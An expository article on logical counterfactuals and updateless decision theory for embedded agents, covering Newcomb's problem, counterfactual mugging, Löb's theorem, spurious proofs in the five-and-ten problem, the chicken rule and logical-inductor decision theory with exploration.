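# Logical counterfactuals and updatelessness for agents that are part of their world

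## Why an agent inside its world has trouble asking "what if I did otherwise?"

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions. The usual method is to work out what each action would lead to, then take the one with the best expected result. To do this, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took each action, including the ones it will not take. People answer such questions all day without noticing, but it is surprisingly hard to write down a formal procedure that answers them when the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about. It is hardest when the agent is a program that can read its own code.

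A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation, such as the agent's own program, gave an output that it does not give. Updatelessness means that the agent keeps following the plan that looked best before it observed anything. Much of the work on both ideas comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the online forum LessWrong.

### Outside the world and inside it

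*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the difficulty with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function that takes button presses and returns pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, and the only thing he may be unsure of is which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. To choose well, he compares the possible inputs and picks the one whose output scores highest.

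AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, formalizes Alexei's situation. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

Emmy, the other character, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about and tries to change. She is smaller than that world and cannot store a complete model of her surroundings, which may contain copies of her or other agents that can predict her. She also has no function that takes her actions as input, because there is only one world and her action is one of the facts about it.

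Suppose Emmy is a deterministic program and knows her own code. Her action follows from the code by calculation, much as 56 follows from 7 × 8. Suppose she does the calculation and finds that she will take action A. She cannot then use standard probability theory or classical logic to work out what would happen if she took B. Probability theory defines the probability of an outcome given B as the probability of the outcome and B together, divided by the probability of B. Emmy is certain that she will not take B, so both numbers are zero and the answer is 0/0, which is undefined. In classical logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false first half is true whatever its second half, so "if I take B, I get a fortune" and "if I take B, I get nothing" are both true.

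An ordinary counterfactual, such as "what if the sun suddenly went out?", describes something that did not happen but that we can imagine without contradiction. Emmy's question is closer to asking what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover logically impossible suppositions.

People often try to solve this by pointing out that Emmy may know her code perfectly but cannot be sure of the hardware it runs on. The probability of B is then tiny rather than zero, so she can divide by it. But Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. For this agent, going right is a sign of damage, and a damaged agent can expect many other things to go wrong. So it goes left, and would keep doing so even if the right path were better.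 Its expectation for going right is well defined, but it is based on malfunctions and doesn't help the agent judge the path.

Someone reading a decision problem can easily see what each action would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant explain that this is because whoever wrote the problem has already separated the agent from it, leaving a gap that this agent or another could fill. Making that separation is most of the difficulty, and an agent inside the problem cannot observe where it lies. Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and agents simply make them up, but they do not think this dissolves the puzzle. People reliably take the larger of two sums of money, and nobody has yet written down a procedure for how they do it.

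So far the question has been what would follow if the agent acted differently. An agent can also ask what the world would have been like if it had observed something different, and whether that unreal situation should affect what it does now. A complete theory of the consequences of actions would not settle this, because an agent could know exactly what each action leads to and still wonder whether to care about a situation it knows it is not in. The standard puzzle about actions is Newcomb's problem, and the standard puzzle about observations is counterfactual mugging.

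### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers were arguing about the consequences of actions not taken long before anyone worried about programs that read their own code. In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. The agent may take the opaque box alone, or both. Beforehand, a reliable predictor has forecast the choice, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this except the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs like this:

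| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by conditional expectation, which is the expected payoff when the agent treats the action as a piece of evidence. Taking one box is good evidence that the predictor foresaw it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works the sum for a predictor that is right 90% of the time:

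- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An EDT agent therefore takes one box. It would do the same with a much less accurate predictor, since taking one box has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they would cause. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent's choice now cannot change that. If the agent assigns probability q to the million being there, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is, regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

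Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two quantities as E(U | A = a) and E(U(a)). The first is the average utility among agents who do a. The second is the average utility if something outside the model set everyone's action to a. To compute the second, one writes an equation for each variable in terms of its causes, then replaces the equation for the action with the constant a. Everything causally before the action keeps its value, including the prediction in Newcomb's problem. E(U(a)) is one version of what the later literature calls a counterfactual expectation, which is the utility an agent assigns to what would happen if it took an action, however it calculates that utility.

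For an embedded agent, it is not obvious which equation to delete. Suppose the predictor made its forecast by running a copy of the agent's program. If the agent imagines changing only its own output, it imagines a world where the same program gives two different results for the same input. If it also imagines changing the copy's output, the prediction changes with the choice, and taking one box is better. The same problem arises in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one of two robots running the same code should act as if it were controlling both, and observe that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

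Neal thinks the predictor's method matters a great deal. In scenarios that someone could actually stage, the predictor would sort people into categories and use statistics about how each category tends to choose, and Neal argues for taking both boxes in those cases. Near-perfect prediction, in Neal's view, would instead require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, where having the right mental processes is enough for having a mind, the participant could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box, so CDT recommends taking only one box.

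Sjölander also takes a policy-maker's view and asks what would happen if a whole population adopted EDT or CDT. Switching everyone from EDT to CDT gains each person the $1,000 in the transparent box, but it may also make the predictor more likely to predict that they will take both boxes. If agents' models are accurate and EDT leads them to take one box, CDT comes out ahead only when the probability of that prediction rises by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is one in a thousand with Newcomb's figures. The EDT population would therefore be richer if the predictor were even slightly sensitive to how people decide.

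As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, defenders of CDT can agree that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor came along. They can still hold that taking one box is irrational once the boxes are on the table.

### Proofs about one's own program

If Emmy's action follows from her code by calculation, one natural way for her to reason about it is by proof. The usual setting is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Sentences about numbers can also describe what a computer program does, and can even describe proofs. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, a number can encode a proof, so "some number encodes a valid PA proof of φ" is itself a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians abbreviate this sentence as □φ and read it as "φ is provable".

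It would be natural to expect PA to prove □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ", for every sentence φ. After all, people who use PA believe that whatever it proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that PA can do this only where it is redundant. According to Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. In box notation:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

When φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. So if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

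Löb's theorem matters for decisions because some programs act on proofs. If a program is built to do X when it finds a proof that it does X, then finding the proof makes the program do X. The proof helps make its own conclusion true, which proofs don't normally do. For such a conclusion φ, PA can often prove □φ → φ, and then PA also proves φ, by Löb's theorem.

Levine illustrates this with FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that can read its opponent's code. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots play each other, this rule seems circular, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proved φ, each program would find the proof it needs and cooperate, so φ would be true. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem,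 PA therefore proves φ, and both programs cooperate.

Self-fulfilling proofs work out well for the FairBots, but they can just as easily be bad. In the five-and-ten problem, one leads an agent to take a five-dollar bill when it could have had a ten. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire explains that so much of the institute's work cites Löb's theorem, from 1955, because it captures the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

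### Uncertainty about mathematics

A real program seldom has time to prove what it will do before it has to act, so it needs a way to represent uncertainty about its own output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer running a known algorithm. Someone might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, or because the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even and they have not done the calculation themselves. The second kind is called logical uncertainty, and thinking longer will eventually resolve it, though it will not reveal how the coin landed.

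Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a true mathematical statement follows from anything. A reasoner who obeyed the rule perfectly would have to be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. It would also be certain of every output of its own program, so Emmy would again get 0/0.

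The main tool for handling logical uncertainty is the logical inductor. It treats each sentence of logic as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price on a given day is the probability it assigns to the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. A logical inductor is an algorithm whose prices no efficient trader with bounded risk can exploit for unlimited profit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute each day's trades grows at most polynomially with the number of days. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying one share a day, so a logical inductor cannot leave the price there.

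Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such algorithms exist and that the prices reflect patterns well before proofs are found. For example, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for large n. They acknowledged that their algorithm is far too slow to use, that its guarantees concern the long run, and that it does not make decisions. An agent can use the prices to assign a probability to "I will take B" before it has worked out what it will do, but the resulting expectation for B may still not be sensible, as with the agent that never goes right.

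### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where nobody disputes what each action leads to. Omega, a being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and the coin came up tails. It then asks you for $100. Omega would have given you $10,000 on heads, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of the game before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

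Seen from where you now stand, paying simply loses $100. Seen from before the toss, it looks different. A person who would refuse gets nothing on either side of the coin. For a person who would pay, the expected gain is

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Anyone who had known about the game in advance would have committed to paying. The puzzle is whether someone has a reason to pay if they made no such commitment and have already seen tails.

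EDT's attention to evidence leads it to take one box in Newcomb's problem, where CDT takes two, but according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both refuse to pay Omega. A CDT agent sees that paying causes nothing except the loss of $100. An EDT agent has already taken into account that the coin landed tails, and given tails, people who pay end up $100 poorer than people who don't.

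Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about whether to pay. One argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens had better do X when Y happens. Another replied that the coin had already landed on the losing side, so paying $100 now could not make the $10,000 more likely. A third invented No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Whether to pay then depends on which being one should have expected to meet. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, a plan to pay is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a plan to refuse is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only while p is below about a third. This calculation has to use the value of p from before the meeting, because p drops to zero once Omega appears.

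Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to follow the policy that looks best under its prior, regardless of what it has observed since. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In Nesov's case, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 under that prior and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays.

The same structure appears without Omega in a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating what he really believes, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If Alice draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she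 will lose a full dollar whenever she hides one. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents a game on average, while never showing any card costs her 25. An updateless Alice therefore keeps her low card hidden, accepting a loss to keep the secret for a high draw that she can see did not happen.

Demski and Garrabrant find UDT elegant but see a serious obstacle to using it for an agent like Emmy. A plan made in advance can cover only situations the planner foresaw. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she will eventually encounter possibilities that her prior left out and that her earlier self therefore did not plan for.

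## Agents that search for proofs about their own actions

FairBot decides what to do by looking for a proof about its opponent. An agent can choose among its own actions similarly, if it takes "what would happen if I did a?" to mean "what can I prove follows from my doing a?" In the simplest setting, the world is a program that runs the agent's program and then returns a number, the agent's utility. The agent can read both programs. A() denotes the action that the agent's program returns, and U() denotes the utility that the world's program returns.

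In 2010 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev posted an agent of this kind on LessWrong, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, building on ideas of Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai. It works in three steps:

1. Go through all proofs up to some maximum length.
2. Note every theorem of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u".
3. Find the theorem with the largest u, and take its action a.

In Newcomb's problem, the world's program runs A() once to fill the opaque box and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. Both runs give the same result, so there are short proofs that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000, and the agent takes one box. Neither proof requires analyzing the agent's code.

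The agent takes only one action, so one of these two theorems has a false premise. Slepnev argued that this does no harm. The agent acts on the theorem with the largest u, which makes that theorem's premise true, so it gets u as long as the axioms prove only truths. Under the same condition, it cannot find a proof that it will not take both boxes. If it did, then with a little more searching it could also prove that taking both yields a billion dollars, because anything follows from a false premise. It would then take both, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood.

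This argument shows only that the theorem the agent acts on is not spurious. The agent still has to find a non-spurious theorem about its best action before the search ends, and how long that takes depends on the world. Slepnev later called the maximum proof length "a magic constant". An agent could do without the constant by stopping as soon as it has a theorem for each action, but some of those theorems might be spurious.

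### The five-and-ten problem

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that valid proofs can mislead such an agent, according to Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The usual illustration is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten, which Demski and Garrabrant write as two short programs. The world's program returns 10 if A() = 10 and 5 if A() = 5. The agent's program spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

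(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Since the ten is plainly worth more, one would expect the search to come up empty. But let S be the sentence

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)

PA can carry out the following argument, which uses only the code of the two programs:

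1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the agent's search, if it is long enough, finds a proof that favors the $5. The agent takes the $5, so A() = 5.
3. The world's program returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A() = 10 is false, so the second half of S is true as well, like any "if … then" sentence with a false first half.
5. So S is true. This establishes that if S is provable, then S: □S → S.
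6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

All six lines are correct, and S is a true sentence about this agent. PA can also prove "A() = 10 → U() = 10" from the world's code. The two sentences are consistent, and together they imply that the agent does not take the $10, which is true. The agent's mistake is to treat S, the sentence "A() = 10 → U() = 0", as a forecast of what would happen if it took the $10. S only rules out the case where the agent takes the $10 and U() is not 0. It is true because the agent never takes the $10, and it gives no information about what the $10 is worth.

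Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a provable statement of the form "if I did this, that would follow" that holds only because the agent will not do it. They stress that thinking for longer does not correct the error, since rejecting the ten keeps the statement true.

Checking whether the agent's beliefs are true would not catch the error either. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and an agent that relies on a function to assign probabilities to sentences. The function assigns 99% probability to both "action 1 yields 1" and "action 2 yields 5". The agent takes action 2, and both sentences turn out true.

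The agent in the example takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default, which Demski and Garrabrant admit is a slight cheat. They also consider an agent that accepts any proof about what the two actions yield and then takes the better action. Its choice depends on the order in which it finds the proofs. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proofs of what each action actually pays are very short.

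Slepnev points out, however, that one could put a long, complicated calculation in the part of the world's program that runs when the agent takes the ten. The honest proof then has to work through the calculation. The spurious proof can skip it, so it stays about as short as before and may now come first. If the calculation gave 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the correct bill for a spurious reason. More refined rules based on proof length also have counterexamples, such as the one in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

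In Slepnev's example, the agent gets its proofs from a separate program and checks each one before acting on it. The program searches only for a proof that the worse action is best. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists and passes the check, so the agent takes the worse action even though it accepts only valid proofs.

Making the agent uncertain about its situation doesn't help much. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still apply the same reasoning to the case where it does.

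### The chicken rule

The spurious proof works only because PA is free to prove that the agent will not take the ten. The chicken rule takes that freedom away: if the agent proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. Nesov arrived at an explicit version in the spring of 2011, in the words "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". That December, Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published an agent that uses it, and described the rule as playing chicken with the universe. The agent does the following:

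1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a number u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof of a sentence stops only if there is one, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether the sentence has a proof of any length.

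Now give this agent the five-and-ten problem, let it check the $10 before the $5 in its first step, and try the Löbian argument again:

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. PA then proves A() = 10 → U() = 0, which is half of S. From the world's code it also proves A() = 10 → U() = 10. U() cannot be both, so PA proves A() ≠ 10.
3. The agent's first step detects this, and the agent takes the $10. At this point in the old argument it took the $5.
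4. So A() = 10 and U() = 10, and the second half of S is false.

The old argument relied on the premise "if S is provable, then S is true". For this agent, a proof of S would make S false, so that argument can't use Löb's theorem to prove S. If PA is sound (everything it proves is true), then it does not prove S. By the same reasoning, it does not prove any other wrong value for either action. The agent finds that taking the five is worth 5 and taking the ten is worth 10, so it takes the ten.

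Slepnev first wrote that a wrong value would make the formal system inconsistent, then corrected this to "unsound" when a reader objected. Soundness is the stronger assumption, because a consistent theory can still prove false sentences. The agent has to assume soundness without proof. PA cannot prove even its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the chicken rule will never fire. *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) describes a problem in which this limitation leads agents with the rule to choose badly.

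If PA is sound, the agent never has to carry out its threat. The threat alone prevents PA from proving that the agent will avoid any given action, so, as Demski puts it, there is a consistent model of the agent's beliefs for every action. The agent is still deterministic, but its determinism is, in Slepnev's phrase, "just out of the formal system's reach". Demski also treats exploration, in which an agent occasionally takes an action to learn its consequences, as a probabilistic analogue of the rule.

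Slepnev did not claim that the agent works in every world. In games between players with different payoffs or different programs, there is often an action whose utility PA cannot determine, and the agent then gives up at its second step.

### Searching from the best outcome down

A later version, in Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, has no separate chicken rule. The agent has a list of possible outcomes, ordered from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it goes through its actions one by one and checks whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action with such a proof. If no action has one, it moves on to the next outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes the first action in alphabetical order.

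In the five-and-ten problem, the agent begins with the outcome 10. PA proves from the world's code that taking the ten yields 10, so the agent takes it. It never checks whether some action yields 0, because that outcome is further down its list.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, the agent gets 3 for betraying a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both betray, and 0 for cooperating alone. Both copies always do the same thing, so there is no genuine proof that either action yields 3. The agent then looks for a proof that an action yields 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates. It doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because a proof about the world's program accounts for that implicitly.

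The order of the search serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent will not take action a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list, because an impossible premise implies anything. The agent would then either take a, contradicting the proof, or take another action for which PA proves the best outcome. If PA is sound, the agent can only take the other action, and it gets the best outcome. For this part of the argument, Soares and Fallenstein draw on Benson-Tilsen (2014), who analyzed Slepnev's agent.

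People first called this decision theory MUDT, for modal UDT, because modal logic handles operators such as □. Demski now prefers "proof-based decision theory" because he thinks it is not centrally a form of UDT.

The protection covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider the same procedure looking for the best action for a different program, one that always outputs Low. High would give 3, Med 2 and Low 1. PA proves that the program never outputs Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. If the procedure happens to check Med before High, it recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein find this troubling and doubt that logical implication is the right way to formalize such suppositions. People can easily see that High would have been better, even though they are not the program.

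The agent also needs a proof to exist. If the world contains real randomness, or other agents that are searching for proofs about what this agent will do, PA may not prove that any action leads to a good outcome.

### When the search has to stop

Halting oracles do not exist, so an agent that can actually be run has to limit its proof search. One might hope that this limit would also exclude the Löbian proofs, since Löb's theorem guarantees only that a proof exists and does not bound its length.

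*AI cooperation in practice*, which Slepnev posted under the name Cousin it, presents an early puzzle about a program that looks through all proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that the program itself returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. If not, it does the same for 2, then for 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. Slepnev concluded that the program returns 1, even though the search for 1 may seem bound to fail because nothing gets it started.

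Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with limited resources. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ[k] be a sentence that mentions the number k. The theorem then runs as follows:

- Suppose PA proves that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] holds for every k above some number.
- Then there is a threshold such that, for every k above it, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

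Let the first five-and-ten agent, the one without a chicken rule, search all proofs of up to k symbols, and let S[k] be the sentence S about that agent. If S[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, the agent finds a proof that favors the $5 and takes it, which makes S[k] true. By the theorem, the agent therefore takes the $5 for every k above some threshold. An agent with a very short search may take the $10 because it finds no relevant proof, and extending its search past the threshold then makes its choice worse.

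Critch's theorem relied on assumptions about how efficiently a formal system can check its own proofs, including that it can verify a proof of a given length with an internal proof of proportional length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) removed these assumptions for one system, PA with two extra symbols for the moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough because the argument only has to verify proofs far shorter than k. They wrote the whole proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

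Their theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Levine lists as an open problem how many more symbols PA might need to prove P if it needs k symbols to prove □P → P. Levine suggests starting with a weak formal system and two explicit programs, and tabulating the shortest search length at which they begin to cooperate. The same kind of calculation would show what search length lets a five-and-ten agent find the spurious proof. Nobody yet knows whether a real computer could handle a search of that length.

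Limiting the proof search also weakens the chicken rule. When the agent has an oracle, the rule ensures that PA cannot prove that the agent won't take any particular action. A limited agent's run is a finite calculation, so PA can prove its result, and the rule only ensures that a proof ruling out an action is too long for the agent to find.

Duclaux and colleagues show this with a small program that looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. In a sound system the search must fail, so the program defects. "This program defects" is therefore true and provable, but every proof of it is longer than k symbols. Proving that a search fails can thus require a longer proof than any the search covers. How much longer is connected to another open question, which is how long a proof PA needs to show that no proof of up to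 n symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that the length must be at least some fixed positive power of n, but not whether about n symbols would be enough.

*A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev 2012) uses the difference in length between honest and spurious proofs. The agent searches until it has a theorem about what each action yields. It then searches much longer proofs for one that rules out an action, and takes that action if it finds one. Suppose the first search had stopped at "taking the ten yields 0". That theorem and the honest proof that the ten yields 10 together give a proof that the agent will not take the ten. If the second search reaches far enough to find such a proof, the agent takes the ten, which makes the proof's conclusion false. A sound system cannot prove something false, so the first search cannot have stopped there. The agent does not need a maximum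 proof length chosen in advance, but it is safe only in worlds where the honest proofs are not too much longer than the spurious ones.

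## Decision makers built on logical induction

An agent that acts on proofs is stuck when the proofs it needs are too long to find. Levine notes that an agent may need graded confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do before it has any proof, and the same is true of the agent's own program. The prices of a logical inductor can supply that confidence, so an agent could learn from experience what its actions lead to instead of trying to prove it.

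The simplest agent of this kind follows logical inductor decision theory (LIDT). It faces a sequence of problems, one a day. Write Aₙ for its action on day n, Uₙ for the utility it gets, and Pₙ for that day's prices. For each action a, the agent computes the conditional expectation

E(Uₙ | Aₙ = a) = the sum, over possible utilities u, of u × Pₙ(Uₙ = u and Aₙ = a) / Pₙ(Aₙ = a)

and takes the action with the highest value. Afterwards the inductor learns what the agent did and what it got, and traders who bet well have more money for the next day. LIDT treats the action as evidence, so it is a form of EDT.

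### Why the agent has to explore

The formula divides by the price of "Aₙ = a". When that price is close to zero, almost nothing constrains the result, and the five-and-ten problem returns. For example, if the five-dollar bill is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1, there is a logical inductor whose prices lead the agent to take the $5 forever.

Such an inductor gives a single trader most of the money at the start. The trader buys and sells conditional contracts, which are bets that become void if their condition turns out false, to hold the expected utility of taking the five near 0.5 and that of taking the ten near 0. The agent therefore takes the five. The contracts on the five were priced accurately and those on the ten are void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Another trader could correctly bet that taking the ten is worth 1, but those contracts would also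 be void, so it would make no money from them.

This is a worst case, and a typical inductor may contain no such trader. Researchers consider worst cases because the behavior of logical inductors is hard to analyze precisely. In this problem, it would also help to make the inductor respect propositional logic and give probability 1 to any sentence with a known proof, since the proofs of what each bill pays are short. But LIDT is meant for problems where such proofs are not available.

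The usual repair is exploration. Choose a small number ε and have the agent do the following:

1. If the price of "I will take the five" is below ε, take the five.
2. If the price of "I will take the ten" is below ε, take the ten.
3. Otherwise, take the bill with the higher conditional expectation.

If the market is too confident that the agent will avoid the ten, the agent takes it. The rich trader could try to prevent this by holding the price of "I will take the ten" just above ε, but it would then pay about ε a share for a false sentence every day and eventually run out of money. So the agent sometimes takes the ten, the contracts that value the ten at 0 come due, and the trader loses its money. In the long run the agent takes the ten on all but a fraction ε of days.

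It would not be enough for the market to assign each action probability ε, because the trader loses money only when the agent actually takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. If it could tell that it was not about to explore, it could treat days without exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about them from exploring. They therefore like the rule that an agent too sure of its action should take a different one.

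Letting ε shrink over time, say to 1/n on day n, would eventually stop the agent from wasting effort, but it would also let a trader prevent exploration forever on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The thresholds on those days add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so a trader who buys one share on each of those days to hold the price just above the threshold loses only a bounded amount in total. To be safe, the agent has to explore infinitely often on every set of days that is easy to describe.

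### When exploration misleads

Exploring can also be dangerous, since a single bad action may be a disaster. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that any agent with an exploration step would rewrite itself to remove the step as it matured. An agent has a good reason to explore if it believes that the action is not an irreversible trap and that what it learns will be worth more than the temporary loss. LIDT cannot weigh these things because it scores each day separately, so later gains cannot make up for a loss today.

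Even where exploration is harmless, it shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. Stealing might turn out very well as a rare exploratory action, because the interviewer may not predict it or may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing. But the interviewer would not hire an agent that stole habitually. An agent that judged stealing by its explorations would therefore overestimate how well a habit of stealing would turn out.

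A variant of the five-and-ten problem puts numbers on this. The agent gets the bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability that the market gave to its taking the five. The market here acts as the predictor in a Newcomb's problem, and it knows exactly as much as the agent does. Let p be that probability. Then:

- taking the five pays 5 + 100p
- taking the ten pays 10 + 100p

By the time the agent acts, p is fixed and the agent can look it up. Its value doesn't depend on whether the agent is about to explore, so every exploration shows that taking the ten pays $5 more. The agent learns to take the ten almost always, and with ε = 0.01 it gets about $10 + $1 = $11 a day. An agent that almost always took the five would get about $5 + $99 = $104 a day.

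So LIDT, whose definition looks like EDT's, behaves like CDT when the predictor cannot foresee its exploration. If the predictor can foresee it, the agent gets the reward when it explores by taking the five, and it learns to take the five. Unpredictable exploration also causes failure in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both begin by cooperating. When the agent defects to explore, its defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so they pay off and the agent learns to defect. The opponent notices and defects as well.

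More ordinary learning algorithms have a similar limit. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a value for each action from the rewards it receives. They proved that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In the example above, regularly taking the five is not ratifiable, because the ten pays more under any fixed prediction.

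LIDT has another problem that better exploration would not solve. Let b be a mathematical bit whose value the agent has worked out, but to which a very powerful predictor still assigns equal probabilities of 0 and 1. The agent takes either a $5 or a $10 bill and keeps it. If b is 1, it also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that it takes the five when b is 0. The best plan is to take the five when b is 0 and the ten when b is 1, which pays $5 or $110, an average of $57.50. LIDT takes the ten both times and averages $10. When b is 0, the prediction does not affect its payoff, and when b is 1, its choice cannot affect what it would have done if b were 0. This is counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact in place of the coin. UDT would choose a plan using its prior, but a logical inductor has no obvious prior to go back to. An agent could instead let an early stage of the inductor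 choose the plan.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which dates from late 2016, does without exploration. It gives the agent a list of embedders. An embedder is a function that takes an action and returns a utility, so it is a version of the world with a hole where the agent goes. Calculating an embedder's output may be too hard, but the logical inductor can estimate it. Each day, the agent does the following:

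1. For each embedder, estimate what utility it returns when ADT itself fills the hole. Discard the embedder if this differs from the expected real utility by more than some tolerance, which shrinks to zero over time.
2. For each remaining embedder, estimate how much an agent could get by choosing the strategy that scores best in it.
3. Pick the embedder with the highest such figure, and act on its best strategy.

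The agent is optimistic because it believes whichever surviving embedder predicts the highest payoff. If that prediction is too high, the agent gets less than expected, and the embedder starts to fail the first step, called the reality filter.

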